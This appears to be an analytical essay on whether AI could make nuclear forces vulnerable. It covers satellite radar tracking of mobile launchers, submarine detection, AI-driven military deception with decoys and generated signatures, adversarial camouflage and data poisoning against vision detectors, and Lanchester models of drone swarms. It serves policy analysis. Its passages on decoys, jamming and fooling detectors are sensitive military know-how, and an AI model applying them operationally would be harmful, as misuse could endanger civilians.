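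A surprise attack would be much easier. Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons in peacetime, as pimpale points out, so an attacker could aim at the garrisons without tracking the launchers. Tracking matters once the launchers have dispersed, and a government would probably order them to disperse in a serious crisis.

### Following a whole force from orbit

The operator of the SkySat imaging satellites plans to increase their passes over a given place from six a day to as many as 30, which would cut the average revisit time (the interval between passes) to 48 minutes. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres per hour could travel 32 kilometres in that time. Cameras also need daylight and fairly clear skies, which occur together only about 30 per cent of the time over land. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of hourly weather at four American submarine and bomber bases and found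 that satellites could have photographed all four at once less than 1 per cent of the time.

Radar can fill these gaps, because it does not depend on light or weather. Military planners want two kinds of radar data from orbit:

- Synthetic aperture radar combines the echoes that a satellite receives as it moves into a detailed picture of the ground. It can image parked vehicles, but only over a small area at high resolution.
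- Moving-target radar detects vehicles from the slight change in frequency that their motion causes in the echo. It loses a launcher that stops.

Even a short gap in radar coverage can let a mobile missile launcher escape tracking, according to a research proposal in the Stanton Foundation's *Stanton 2021 Nuclear Security Grant Program*. The proposal represents the attacker's knowledge as a probability distribution over the launcher's possible locations, which narrows with each observation and spreads during each gap. The defender can predict when satellites will pass, so it can move its launchers only during gaps and hide them the rest of the time. A gap of tens of minutes gives a launcher time to move tens of kilometres, and the attacker cannot find it again while it stays hidden.

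The attacker also has to track every launcher. Some will be out of sight when leaders decide whether to attack, so tracking must begin days or weeks earlier. Suppose a system has a 99 per cent chance of keeping track of a given launcher through any one day. If it cannot find launchers again after losing them, it has an 87 per cent chance of still tracking that launcher after two weeks, but only about a 6 per cent chance of still tracking all 20.

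Near-continuous coverage takes many satellites. Fetter and Sankaran describe a 2007 US Congressional Budget Office study of a system of 21 radar satellites. The system would have cost $33–46 billion to design and build, and about as much again to operate for 20 years. It could have imaged a given area at one-metre resolution only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. Raising that to 75 per cent would have taken 88 satellites.

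MacDonald, in *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), worked out how large a system would have to be to support an actual attack. The thesis links several models:

1. MacDonald designed sets of satellite orbits and simulated many random cases to estimate how often the satellites would detect launchers.
2. A second model calculated how uncertain the attacker would be about each launcher's position.
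3. A geometric model then planned the attack, in effect by covering the area where a launcher might be with the areas that individual warheads would destroy.
4. MacDonald ran such attacks against a peer of the attacker and against a weaker state, drawing on real nuclear forces, to find how many satellites the attacker needed.

The answer was 50 or more satellites, depending on the conditions, at a total cost of a few hundred billion dollars.

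Small satellites may lower the cost estimate. The Finnish company ICEYE builds radar satellites that weigh 85 kilograms and cost $5–10 million each, but they are cheap partly because each covers only about a hundredth as much ground as a satellite in the 2007 study. Matching 88 of the large satellites would take about 8,800 small ones, which would cost $44–88 billion before launch. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that each additional large satellite would cost about $1 billion, so at present prices the small ones would save at most half the money. Mass production might increase the savings.

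MacDonald's thesis also found that a defender could defeat radar tracking with countermeasures that were cheap or already available, and that space radar was therefore unlikely to undermine mobile missiles. This conclusion doesn't depend on the price of satellites. The Stanton proposal gives jammers and simple physical decoys as examples of such countermeasures. They can be decisive because radar is the only sensor that can watch large areas at night and through cloud, so an attacker whose radar is blocked loses that costly coverage.

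In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) also doubted that a proposed American space radar could persistently track China's DF-31 missiles, though he accepted that the huge US arsenal left their survival uncertain. In the talk *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald (2023) argued that earlier scholars had assumed states would operate their launchers badly. He said that simple changes in how crews operate could make the missiles survivable today, and that some technical countermeasures are already in service.

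### Hitting a launcher after finding it

Long-range ballistic missiles take 20 to 40 minutes to arrive, and by then a launcher that received warning will have moved. The attacker could fire enough warheads to cover everywhere it might have gone. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this takes between several and a dozen warheads for a launcher confined to one road, and at least several dozen for one that can choose between roads or drive across country. Attacking 100 launchers would require 1,200 warheads at 12 per launcher. At 36 per launcher, it would require 3,600, more than twice the 1,550 deployed warheads that the New START treaty allowed the United States.

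The attacker could instead send new coordinates to missiles in flight. The United States has avoided this for its nuclear missiles because an enemy might interfere with the link or divert the warhead. Current ballistic warheads also can't manoeuvre after they separate from the missile, about ten minutes after launch. Even an attacker who could track launchers perfectly would therefore need a very large arsenal or new missiles.

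North Korea is the most plausible exception. Its territory and arsenal are small, and it can afford fewer countermeasures than Russia or China, though either country might help it. The US military has funded research on using machine learning to anticipate North Korean missile launches and track the launchers. Fetter and Sankaran also think interceptors might be able to hit North Korean missiles while their engines are still burning. This phase lasts only three to five minutes, so the interceptors must be close by, and nobody has proposed a workable way to intercept missiles in this phase when they are launched from deep inside Russia or China.

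### Listening for submarines

Submarines are even harder to find, because light and radio waves do not travel far in seawater. Sound does, so navies rely mainly on sonar. Passive sonar picks up the sound of a submarine's machinery and propeller without revealing the listener, who can work out the submarine's position by manoeuvring and taking several bearings. Active sonar sends out a pulse and detects the echo.

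During the Cold War, passive sonar left Soviet submarines exposed for long periods. As pimpale recounts, the United States laid underwater microphones between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where Soviet submarines had to pass to get within range of American targets. A layer of the ocean called the deep sound channel traps sound and carries it for hundreds of miles. The microphones gave a submarine's rough position, and aircraft and other submarines then searched the area.

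Longer-range missiles let Soviet submarines stay in defended waters near home, known as bastions. The US Navy responded by towing microphone arrays behind ships and tapping Soviet undersea cables. The commander of the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s said his staff could count the Soviet missile submarines and knew exactly where they were. The Soviet Union could have damped the vibrations of the submarines' machinery, but the damping equipment was difficult to install. Countermeasures for today's mobile launchers, by contrast, are cheap.

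Modern submarines are much quieter than older ones. In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) writes that passive sonar ranges appear to be shrinking for all submarines despite better sensors and software, and that nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they occasionally collide. The United States also has fewer attack submarines to hunt with. It had 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 and 50 in 2022.

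### Magnetism, waves and gravity

Submarines disturb their surroundings in other ways, but these effects fade quickly with distance. A steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and the distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, so a sensor 1,000 times more sensitive detects a submarine only ten times farther away. According to Fetter and Sankaran, conventional magnetic sensors can detect a submarine a few hundred metres away, and quantum sensors might reach a few kilometres, or perhaps 10 at the theoretical limit. Natural fluctuations in the Earth's field are far larger than the signal, and a submarine could release hundreds or thousands of cheap magnetic decoys.

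Radar satellites might in theory detect the surface waves a submarine makes. A submarine moving fast at shallow depth raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a radar could perhaps pick up if its operators already knew where to point it. A missile submarine moving at 5 knots, 100 metres down, makes no detectable waves. Sensors that measure tiny changes in gravity would be hard to deceive, but their range is at best a few hundred metres.

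### How much ocean there is to search

American missile submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres of ocean while staying within range of Russia. A reliable stationary sensor with a range of 5 kilometres, far better than any magnetic detector in service, would cover about 79 square kilometres. An attacker would need nearly 4 million of them to cover the whole area.

The attacker could move the sensors instead. A drone that flies at 120 kilometres per hour and sweeps a strip 10 kilometres wide covers 28,800 square kilometres a day. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that scanning the whole area once a day would take about 10,000 drones in continuous flight, or 100,000 underwater vehicles moving at a tenth of the speed. Stefanick gives a smaller patrol area, tens of millions of square kilometres. If it were 30 million, the attacker would still need about 1,000 drones in the air or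 10,000 underwater vehicles.

A daily scan would also go out of date quickly. At 5 knots, a submarine can travel about 220 kilometres in a day, so by the next scan it could be anywhere in a circle of more than 150,000 square kilometres. An attacker would need to know its position much more precisely to destroy it, since by pimpale's figures a one-megaton nuclear depth charge destroys a modern missile submarine only within about 3.6 kilometres. An underwater vehicle could follow the submarine after finding it, but Fetter and Sankaran think only a nuclear-powered one would have the necessary speed and endurance.

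American submarines are safe mainly because the ocean is so large. Chinese and Russian submarines stay mostly in bastions near their own coasts, where there is much less water to search, so they are safe mainly because hunting them there is dangerous. About 120 of the same drones could scan the South China Sea's roughly 3.5 million square kilometres daily, but they would have to survive for days or weeks against the Chinese aircraft, ships and air-defence missiles that protect the area.

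### What machine learning adds under water

Machine learning can help most with passive sonar. A submarine's machinery produces faint, steady tones among the sounds of waves, ships and animals. A neural network can learn to pick out these tones, and software can combine weak traces from several microphones.

In open water, the intensity of sound falls roughly with the square of distance, so software that could recognise a sound four times fainter would double the detection range and quadruple the area that each microphone covers. A submarine that emitted a quarter of the sound would cancel this gain. Stefanick adds that every algorithm involves a trade-off between detections and false alarms, and that none can fully compensate for quieter submarines and a noisier ocean.

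*Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026) examines quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics, and finds that only AI processing of passive sonar data improves detection. Sanchez calls this progress evolutionary rather than revolutionary, and considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely to emerge in the coming decades.

Stefanick reaches a similar conclusion for the next 20 years, but for a different reason. The sensors, underwater drones and software that might find an enemy's missile submarines can also protect a country's own, by detecting the attack submarines that hunt them. Stefanick expects this equipment to help the defender first, because it is easier to install and maintain near home than in distant seas.

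Other researchers disagree. David Stupples, in a 2025 article from City St George's, University of London, argues that AI could join many sensors into one network and predict where submarines will go, and that the oceans may become transparent by the 2030s. *Fluid Foundations* similarly argues that marine sensing, much of which scientists are developing to study climate change, could expose submarines more than ever before. Both may be right that there will be many more sensors, but a network of thousands still needs at least one close enough to detect the submarine.

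Climate change may make submarines harder to detect. NATO scientists found that warming seas could sharply shorten sonar ranges in parts of the North Atlantic and western Pacific, because warmer surface water bends sound downwards, according to EHN's *Warming oceans could help submarines hide better from sonar detection*.

China's Transparent Oceans programme is the most ambitious known. Horowitz (2026) told a US congressional commission that it shows China's ambition, but not yet its capacity, to challenge American submarines, and cautioned that public information is limited. Some Chinese articles promote a sensor network that they say would cut the survivability of enemy submarines to 5 per cent, a figure Asia Times reports with significant caveats.

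Even if that figure were correct for missile submarines, it would not make an attack safe. With ten American submarines at sea and a 5 per cent chance of survival for each, the chance that at least one survives is about 40 per cent. An American submarine carries up to 20 missiles, most with several warheads, compared with one missile on a truck.

### Could AI make sensors and interceptors cheap?

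Many of these objections concern cost and numbers, and Pimpale argues that AI could remove them by automating research and engineering. The argument is set between 2032 and 2038 and assumes that either the United States or China has a clear lead in AI. The leading country would use AI to design sensors, missiles and interceptors at a small fraction of their present cost.

The attacker then strikes without warning in peacetime, when the opponent's launchers are in garrison and most of its submarines are in port, so it has to find only the few submarines at sea. Missiles fired from its own submarines close to the coast hit the fixed targets in under ten minutes. Thousands of cheap ground-based interceptors and about 100,000 more in orbit intercept whatever the opponent still launches.

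The assumption about AI software looks safe, and may even be too cautious. The post predicts that AI will complete multi-day tasks by itself in the early 2030s, but in late 2026 the leading models already often finish programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Turning designs into working hardware is less certain. For submarine sensors, pimpale considers mass production a bigger uncertainty than the science, because experienced workers hold much of the necessary knowledge and nobody has written it down.

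Physical tests also take time, however quickly AI produces a design. If AI makes 80 per cent of a project ten times faster and leaves the other 20 per cent unchanged, the project goes only about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI cut the time for that 80 per cent to zero, the project would go only five times faster. This limit is called Amdahl's law, and pimpale accepts that it applies.

If each orbital interceptor weighed one tonne, launching 100,000 of them would cost $50 billion at $500 per kilogram, a price that Fetter and Sankaran think SpaceX's Starship rocket might reach. A superpower could afford that, but at any moment most of the interceptors would be over the wrong part of the Earth. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that a constellation of 30,000 communication satellites would have about two dozen high in the sky above any given point. A constellation of 100,000 would have about 80. If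 interceptors could reach targets over a similar area, several hundred missiles launched together from one region would overwhelm them. The scheme therefore still needs a first strike that destroys almost all of the enemy's missiles.

The lead also has to last long enough to use, and pimpale estimates that the leading country would need two to five years to build the whole system. Pimpale concedes that defenders could add tunnels and decoys fairly quickly, but predicts that an attacker with better AI would overcome each countermeasure faster than the defender could replace it. This prediction is the weakest part of the argument, because some of the best countermeasures require no new technology. A worried government could send more submarines to sea or disperse its launchers within days, which would stop the surprise attack from working.

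The attacker would have to hide its preparations for years to prevent this. Pimpale suggests disguising weapons in orbit as part of a civilian constellation, such as a data centre in space, but admits that espionage could expose the plan. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that winning an AI race would let a country dominate the losers completely. They also warn that a state that expects a rival to gain such dominance has a reason to go to war before that happens.

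## Using AI to hide and to deceive

A government that fears a disarming strike can disperse its launchers without AI, but AI may make the dispersed launchers harder to find. Edward Geist, who co-wrote the 2018 RAND study of AI and nuclear war, has developed this argument in the most detail. Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, suggested that deception could be AI's "killer app", and Geist expanded the idea into a 2023 book, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*.

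In the Second World War, British planners deceived the Germans into expecting the Allied landing near Calais rather than in Normandy. But they worked, according to a description quoted by Geist and Blumenthal, "much in the manner of college students perpetrating a hoax". Commanders have often been reluctant to commit troops and equipment to such schemes, because a deception that the enemy sees through is worse than useless. Geist thinks software could make military deception systematic.

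### The fog of war machine

Geist's name for this software is a "fog of war machine". The idea also appears in Burdette (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report with seven authors, including Geist. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* Robots, which summarises the report, the software would do four jobs:

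- It schedules movements for the gaps between satellite passes.
- It runs decoys, both physical ones and electronic ones that imitate a unit's emissions.
- It generates false radio traffic.
- It chooses which real forces to reveal, and when. A seeker who never saw a real launcher among the decoys would soon learn to ignore them.

The report treats confusing the enemy as an optimisation problem. Software would search for the plan that leaves the enemy most uncertain, within limits such as the available fuel, crews and decoys, and would revise it continuously.

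Generative AI could produce false signals. Geist and Blumenthal describe a method that trains two neural networks against each other. A generator makes fake examples, a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other. The method became known for producing photographs of people who do not exist, but it could also produce a fake radar or radio signature of a missile unit. The side hiding its forces can therefore use a better detector to train a better generator. *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, Insight Turkey's review of Geist's book, makes a similar point about submarines: the techniques that might find them are also the best tools for defeating the search.

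The complete machine is still a concept, but parts of it exist. Corn (2026), in *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War*, writes that generative AI is already being used to fake radar, heat, sound and radio signatures.

Geist expects hiders to benefit more than seekers mainly because hiders know their own forces. Lin (2025), in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, explains that a state can simulate an attack on its own launchers and test many countermeasures, while the attacker has to plan without knowing which ones it will face. But the hider doesn't know exactly which sensors and software the enemy uses, so a disguise that works against its own detector may fail against the enemy's.

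A state hiding its nuclear force also has an easier task than most deceivers. A list of deception maxims that the US Army took from a 1981 CIA project advises planners to make the enemy certain of one falsehood, as the British did with Calais. A state protecting its missile launchers only has to keep the enemy from being sure it can destroy nearly all of them, whatever else the enemy believes.

### A launcher unit with decoys, as the seeker sees it

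Suppose a unit has 10 real launchers and 90 decoys spread along the roads of one region. A satellite image shows 60 apparent launchers in the open, while the other 40 vehicles are under roofs. By the next pass, 48 minutes later, most of the vehicles have moved, and the searching side cannot tell which went where. Ten groups are now sending radio traffic that resembles a command post's. One group raises a real missile in full view, so the searching side cannot dismiss the vehicles around it as fakes.

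The seeker can try to sort the real launchers from the decoys, but has to choose how strict to be. The table assumes 12 warheads for each vehicle attacked, which is Fetter and Sankaran's upper figure for a launcher confined to one road. It also assumes the seeker has found all 100 vehicles and judges each independently.

| Case | Places to strike | Warheads needed | Chance of leaving out at least one real launcher |
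|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys | 10 | 120 | 0% |
| 90 decoys, seeker cannot tell them apart | 100 | 1,200 | 0% |
| Strict test: accepts 90% of launchers and 20% of decoys | 27 | 324 | 65% |
| Loose test: accepts 99% of launchers and 60% of decoys | about 64 | about 770 | 10% |

In the second row, attacking a single unit of ten launchers uses more than three-quarters of the New START limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. The strict test saves most of these warheads, but it will probably miss a launcher, which can then retaliate. If the attacker could cover only half of the 100 places and chose them at random, it would have about a 1 in 1,700 chance of covering all ten launchers.

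Decoys are a bigger problem for a seeker than ordinary vehicles are, because a good detector flags very few ordinary lorries, but the hider builds decoys to trigger it.

The value of decoys depends on their price. If each costs a tenth as much as a launcher, a force with ten launchers could add 90 decoys for the price of nine more launchers. The decoys would raise the number of places to strike to 100. The extra launchers would raise it only to 19, though they would also add missiles. But a decoy that must drive, give off heat and transmit like a real launcher may cost far more than a tenth as much, and a cheap inflatable one may fool only a camera.

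### Changing what the detector sees

A hider can also attack the detector. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors, but an attacker can increase those errors by adjusting the image instead of the weights. The result is an adversarial example, an input altered so that a network misclassifies it. In a digital image, changes too small for a person to notice can be enough, but a pattern on a real vehicle has to work in paint or film, from many angles and in changing light.

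Most physical tests so far have used scale models. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) describes a camouflage pattern designed in a driving simulator, printed on film and wrapped around a 1:18 scale model car. The pattern defeated three groups of detectors in 66 to 73 per cent of cases. This rate was lower than in the simulator, mainly because the simulated scenes did not closely match the real ones.

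*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes another team's tests on 3D-printed model vehicles 18 centimetres long. In one set of images, one type of camouflage hid the vehicles from the detector completely. Another type lowered the detector's confidence to below 0.71, less than the 0.806 it needed to report a vehicle. A lower threshold would recover some of these vehicles but would also cause more false alarms. The team warned that it had few test images.

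Tests on models a few centimetres high are weak evidence of how well camouflage would hide a missile truck from a drone or satellite. *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025) reported that earlier methods performed poorly in the physical world, although its own did better. *VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which develops patterns for clothing, still calls physical camouflage "highly challenging" under drone reconnaissance because the angle and light keep changing.

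Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, found that adversarial attacks threaten US military systems less than academic research implies. The attacker needs to know a great deal about the target system and often has cheaper and more effective ways to hide. A roof, for example, hides equipment from overhead cameras, whatever software analyses the images. The RAND team also found that combining different sensors reduces the risk, because a printed pattern that confuses a camera has little effect on a radar echo.

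The Chinese military is preparing for a broader version of the attack. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that Chinese troops train in "counter-AI warfare". They learn to alter how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, to flood enemy computers with noise, and to feed them junk or poisoned data.

### Poisoned and missing training data

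Data poisoning means planting misleading examples in the data that a network learns from. It can be done without hacking. A state that wants software to recognise a rival's launchers has to train it partly on images of them, and the rival controls much of what those images show. If the rival always parked its launchers beside a certain kind of fuel truck in peacetime, a network might learn to identify the launchers by the truck. In a war, the rival could send the trucks elsewhere, and the network might then miss the launchers.

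The hider can also show very little. Geist and Blumenthal point out that software for detecting fakes needs genuine examples for comparison, and that a careful hider will limit the chances to collect them. They suggest the hider could even add signs of fakery to its real radio traffic.

Scarce examples make a detector hard to test as well as hard to train. Suppose that a detector correctly identifies all of 20 real launchers in a test. Its true miss rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, because a detector that bad would pass the test about one time in twenty. The general rule, for a test with no failures, is:

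highest plausible miss rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of independent test cases

Showing that the detector alone meets the 99.5 per cent standard for a strike on 20 launchers would take about 600 test cases without a miss. Hundreds of photographs of the same launcher at the same parade would not count as separate cases. The tests would also need to include the nets and decoys that the hider plans to use in wartime, which the hider may never have shown.

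Generated images can add variety to a training set. But they can only reflect what the seeker already knows or guesses about the launchers.

### Whether fusion is too hard for computers

According to ScienceBlog, the 2026 RAND report also argues that sensor fusion is NP-hard and that no amount of computing power can therefore guarantee an answer in time to be useful.

The difficulty is working out which records from different sensors belong to the same vehicle. Suppose three sensors each record the same ten vehicles at different times. There are about 3.6 million ways to match the first set of records to the second, and as many to match the second to the third, making about 13 trillion combinations. With 20 vehicles there are about 6 × 10^36. Good algorithms avoid checking every combination, and can match two sets quickly. But the general problem with three or more sets is NP-hard, meaning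 it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. If P does not equal NP, as most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved, no algorithm can solve every case of it quickly.

This argument is weaker than it sounds, because NP-hardness concerns the worst cases. Lin gives two reasons why a seeker might still succeed. The cases that come up in practice may be much easier, for example if the vehicles are far apart and move slowly. Approximate answers can also take much less computation than perfect ones, and some algorithms guarantee an answer within a fixed factor of the best.

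The hider can try to block both of these workarounds. It could make vehicles cross paths out of sight, which gives the seeker harder cases to solve, and Geist and Blumenthal think it might exploit the errors that approximate algorithms make. Even a nearly correct answer may lose track of one launcher, and missing even one matters in a disarming strike. This is a good reason to expect the seeker to have difficulty, but it is not a mathematical guarantee.

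Recent progress in mathematics changes little here. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, held that solving 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the hypothesis is false, with an algorithm that is faster than exponential time on very large inputs. P versus NP remains open, however, and *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on Computational Complexity, explains that the algorithm does not extend to NP problems in general. For example, it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

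The new algorithm wouldn't help a military computer in any case. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

The RAND report has a better argument, which is that even a superintelligent AI cannot analyse information it does not have. Bayes' rule shows why:

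new odds = old odds × (how often a launcher gives this reading ÷ how often a decoy does)

If one of ten similar vehicles is a launcher, the odds that a given vehicle is real are 1 to 9, a 10 per cent chance. If the vehicle looks warm, and real launchers look warm three times as often as decoys, the odds rise to 3 to 9, a 25 per cent chance. If the hider puts a heater in every decoy, decoys look warm as often as launchers, so the chance stays at 10 per cent however fast the searcher's computer is. This argument doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture, but it applies only to differences that the sensors fail to capture.

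### Evidence from Ukraine and the Pacific

The war in Ukraine shows that decoys can still work when both sides have drones overhead and can buy satellite images. Ukraine confused Russian forces with simple decoys in 2022, according to War on the Rocks. Ryan and Singer (2025), in *The Future of Deception in War*, report that Russia sends dozens of decoy drones almost every night to overload Ukraine's air defences and hide the real targets among the decoys.

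Ryan and Singer also describe a Ukrainian attack near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024. Behind Russian lines, drones dropped speakers that played recorded voices to fake the presence of soldiers. Dozens of ground robots, with armed drones overhead, then attacked where the Russians did not expect it and took a section of trench without any Ukrainian soldier crossing the line.

These examples support Geist's view of deception more than his view of AI, since recorded voices and simple dummies do not require AI. Hiding nuclear launchers is also harder, because a decoy launcher may have to fool a whole intelligence service for weeks, while a decoy drone has to fool an air-defence crew for only a few minutes.

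In the Pacific, the evidence comes mostly from training and plans, and it shows China practising both deception and ways to detect it. Defense One (2025) reported that a Chinese air force drone regiment added real and fake targets to its exercises in August 2023, so that operators had to tell them apart. A Chinese study from 2024 described how underwater drones could recognise acoustic decoys and ignore them when attacking a ship.

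The United States has its own forces to hide in the Pacific. In *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific*, Wermeling (2026) examines whether new Army and Marine units with mobile missile launchers could survive against China, and suggests that countering Chinese surveillance may be crucial. Small Wars Journal (2025) reports that the US Army is working on electronic decoys and emitters that "raise the noise floor" around its units, so that an enemy detects something in the area but cannot pick out a precise target.

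### How the seeker can respond

Seekers can add more kinds of sensor. In the earlier example, one heat reading raised the chance that a vehicle was real from 10 to 25 per cent. Three unrelated sensors of the same quality would raise it to 75 per cent if all of them pointed to a launcher. The hider would have to imitate heat, radar echo and radio emissions at once, and keep the signals consistent. Deceiving someone becomes harder as they gain more channels of information, a principle that deception specialists call Jones's Lemma, after the British wartime scientist R. V. Jones. Under the same lemma, more channels can make a deception more convincing if the deceiver controls them.

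Even good sensors may not give an attacker the certainty it needs. An attacker would need seven unrelated sensors of this quality to bring the chance above 99 per cent for one vehicle.

Armies already cross-check in this way. At the US Army's National Training Center, the unit that plays the enemy picks up radio emissions, including those from satellite communications, then uses drones and ground scouts to confirm the target before attacking, according to the Army's *Like Moths to a False Flame*. Ground scouts are hard to replace in a search for nuclear launchers deep inside a rival's territory.

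Persistent surveillance helps the seeker tell decoys from real launchers, which need fuel, repairs and fresh crews. A decoy that never receives any of these will eventually look suspicious. If each decoy has a 2 per cent chance of being exposed each day, the seeker will have identified about 45 per cent of them after a month. The hider can slow this down by swapping vehicles under cover. To keep watching during a war, the seeker also needs expendable sensors, and the Hoover Institution's *The Arsenal of Democracy* recommends that the United States buy large numbers of cheap drones and small satellites for this purpose.

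AI will probably help with all of these responses, since they produce extra data that has to be compared. The Australian Department of Defence's *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* sums up the near-term military use of AI as "find and fool", because AI is better and faster than people at finding objects in clutter but is easy to deceive. With nuclear forces, the hider seems to have the advantage, because an attacker must be right about almost every launcher. In a conventional battle, the seeker can tolerate many more mistakes, because finding half of the enemy's vehicles may be enough to win.

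### The costs of successful deception

Deception can divert attacks to places where people live. Corn asks who is legally responsible if a false signal leads an enemy to bomb civilians. Under the Oslo Manual, a guide to the law of armed conflict, someone who takes control of an enemy's weapon is responsible to the extent of that control. Corn thinks it is much harder to argue that misleading the enemy's decision-makers amounts to control, partly because accepting that argument might excuse the attacker from checking its targets. In a nuclear war, decoys that forced an attacker to strike 100 places instead of 10 would bring far more warheads down on the country using them.

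Analysts disagree about the wider effect on deterrence. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts Geist's view with that of Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who suggest that superintelligent AI could create a temporary opportunity for a disarming strike. According to Geist, fog of war machines could remove that opportunity by denying the attacker a reliable picture of its targets.

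But Geist and Blumenthal did not expect this to make the world calm. Attackers can use deception too, for example to hide preparations for a first strike. If both sides deceive well, neither can judge the offence–defence balance, and even sincere attempts at openness may look like a trick. A government also has no reliable way to find out before a war whether its decoys have worked, so even one with good decoys can't be sure it is safe and might still be tempted to launch on warning.

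## Robots, numbers and the balance between attack and defence

Decoys are only one use for cheap machines. If software can fly an aircraft or steer a boat, armed forces can build far more of them than they could crew and can accept losing many. Whether this helps attackers or defenders depends partly on how much numbers matter in combat.

### Lanchester's square law

In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple mathematical model of two forces shooting at each other. The best-known version describes aimed fire, as Cangiotti, Capolli and Sensi explain in *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021). Every unit can see the enemy and pick a target, so each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting and how effective they are. Suppose R red units fight G green units, and each red unit destroys enemies at a rate r and each green unit at a rate g.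 Then:

rate of red losses = g × G

rate of green losses = r × R

While green loses one unit, red therefore loses (g × G) ÷ (r × R) units. In other words, each small red loss multiplied by r × R equals the matching green loss multiplied by g × G. Adding up these small losses over the whole battle turns each product into a square:

r × R² − g × G² = constant

The side with the larger value of quality × number² wins. Number is squared because each extra unit adds firepower and also spreads the enemy's fire across one more target.

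The 2026 RAND report by Burdette and six colleagues applies this law to an air battle. In the example, which ScienceBlog describes, one side has 300 advanced autonomous fighters with a nine-to-one advantage in quality, and the other has 950 simpler drones. The fighters have a strength of 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones 950² = 902,500, so the drones win. The square root of the difference, 92,500, is about 304, the number of drones left when the last fighter goes down.

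The advanced fighters never achieve nine kills for each loss, because they are so outnumbered. At the start, they destroy drones at a relative rate of 9 × 300 = 2,700 and suffer losses at a rate of 950, a ratio of 2.8 to 1. Over the whole battle, the drones lose 646 aircraft and the fighters lose all 300.

RAND models the nine-to-one advantage on that of the Me 262, a German jet fighter of the Second World War, over the American P-51D Mustang. Since the square root of nine is three, the Americans needed only three times as many aircraft to cancel the advantage. RAND suggests that nine to one is probably about the largest lead in quality a side can get against a sophisticated rival.

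### When quality wins

Lanchester's other model describes unaimed fire. Each side shoots into an area where it believes the enemy to be, so its shots hit more often when more enemies are there. Each side's losses then depend on both numbers multiplied together:

rate of red losses = g × R × G

rate of green losses = r × R × G

The ratio between the two rates no longer changes during the battle, so strength is quality × number. This is the linear law, and it reverses the result of RAND's example.

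| Law | Strength of 300 advanced fighters | Strength of 950 drones | Result | Drones needed for a draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 810,000 | 902,500 | Drones win with about 304 left | 900 |
| Linear | 2,700 | 950 | Fighters win with about 194 left | 2,700 |

The square law fits a fight in the open, where any unit can shoot at any other. The linear law fits artillery firing into a wood, or a series of duels, such as in a narrow street where the larger force has to keep most of its units waiting.

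Data from the Battle of Britain, the Pacific war and the Korean War show no advantage from massing aircraft, even though air combat seems a natural case for the square law. This is a problem for RAND's example, which is an air battle.

Drones might follow the square law more closely than pilots did, because a swarm that shares its sensor data can attack any target that one of its members has found. *Achieving Victory Through Quantity* (McCauley, 2026) summarises a March 2026 article in the *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, that cites Lanchester's square law and proposes using large, interconnected swarms to win through numbers. But an opponent would try to jam the links between the drones, and without those links the swarm may be little more than a group of separate aircraft.

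Both laws also assume that neither side retreats and that extra units never get in each other's way. They help show what an argument about numbers depends on, but they are a poor basis for predicting a real battle.

### What the cheaper force costs

According to RAND, a J-20, China's most advanced crewed fighter in service, would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the XQ-58 Valkyrie, an experimental American drone. At that ratio, 950 robots cost as much as 202 J-20s. If the 300 advanced fighters in the example cost as much as J-20s, the larger force would also be about a third cheaper. The comparison is imperfect because RAND's advanced fighters are autonomous too and might cost less than a crewed jet.

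Whether cheaper aircraft save money depends on which law applies. To match an enemy whose aircraft have a nine-to-one advantage in quality, a force needs three times as many aircraft under the square law, which costs 64 per cent of the enemy's budget (3 ÷ 4.7). Under the linear law it needs nine times as many, which costs 1.9 times the enemy's budget.

A larger price gap would make mass attractive in both cases. The US Air Force is developing robotic aircraft to fly alongside its crewed fighters. CSIS's *CCA Signals a New Era in AI-Driven Air Combat* gives an official estimate of $25–30 million each, about a tenth of the original estimate for a next-generation crewed fighter. If one side's aircraft were a tenth of the price, it could offset a nine-to-one disadvantage in quality while spending slightly less than its opponent, even under the linear law.

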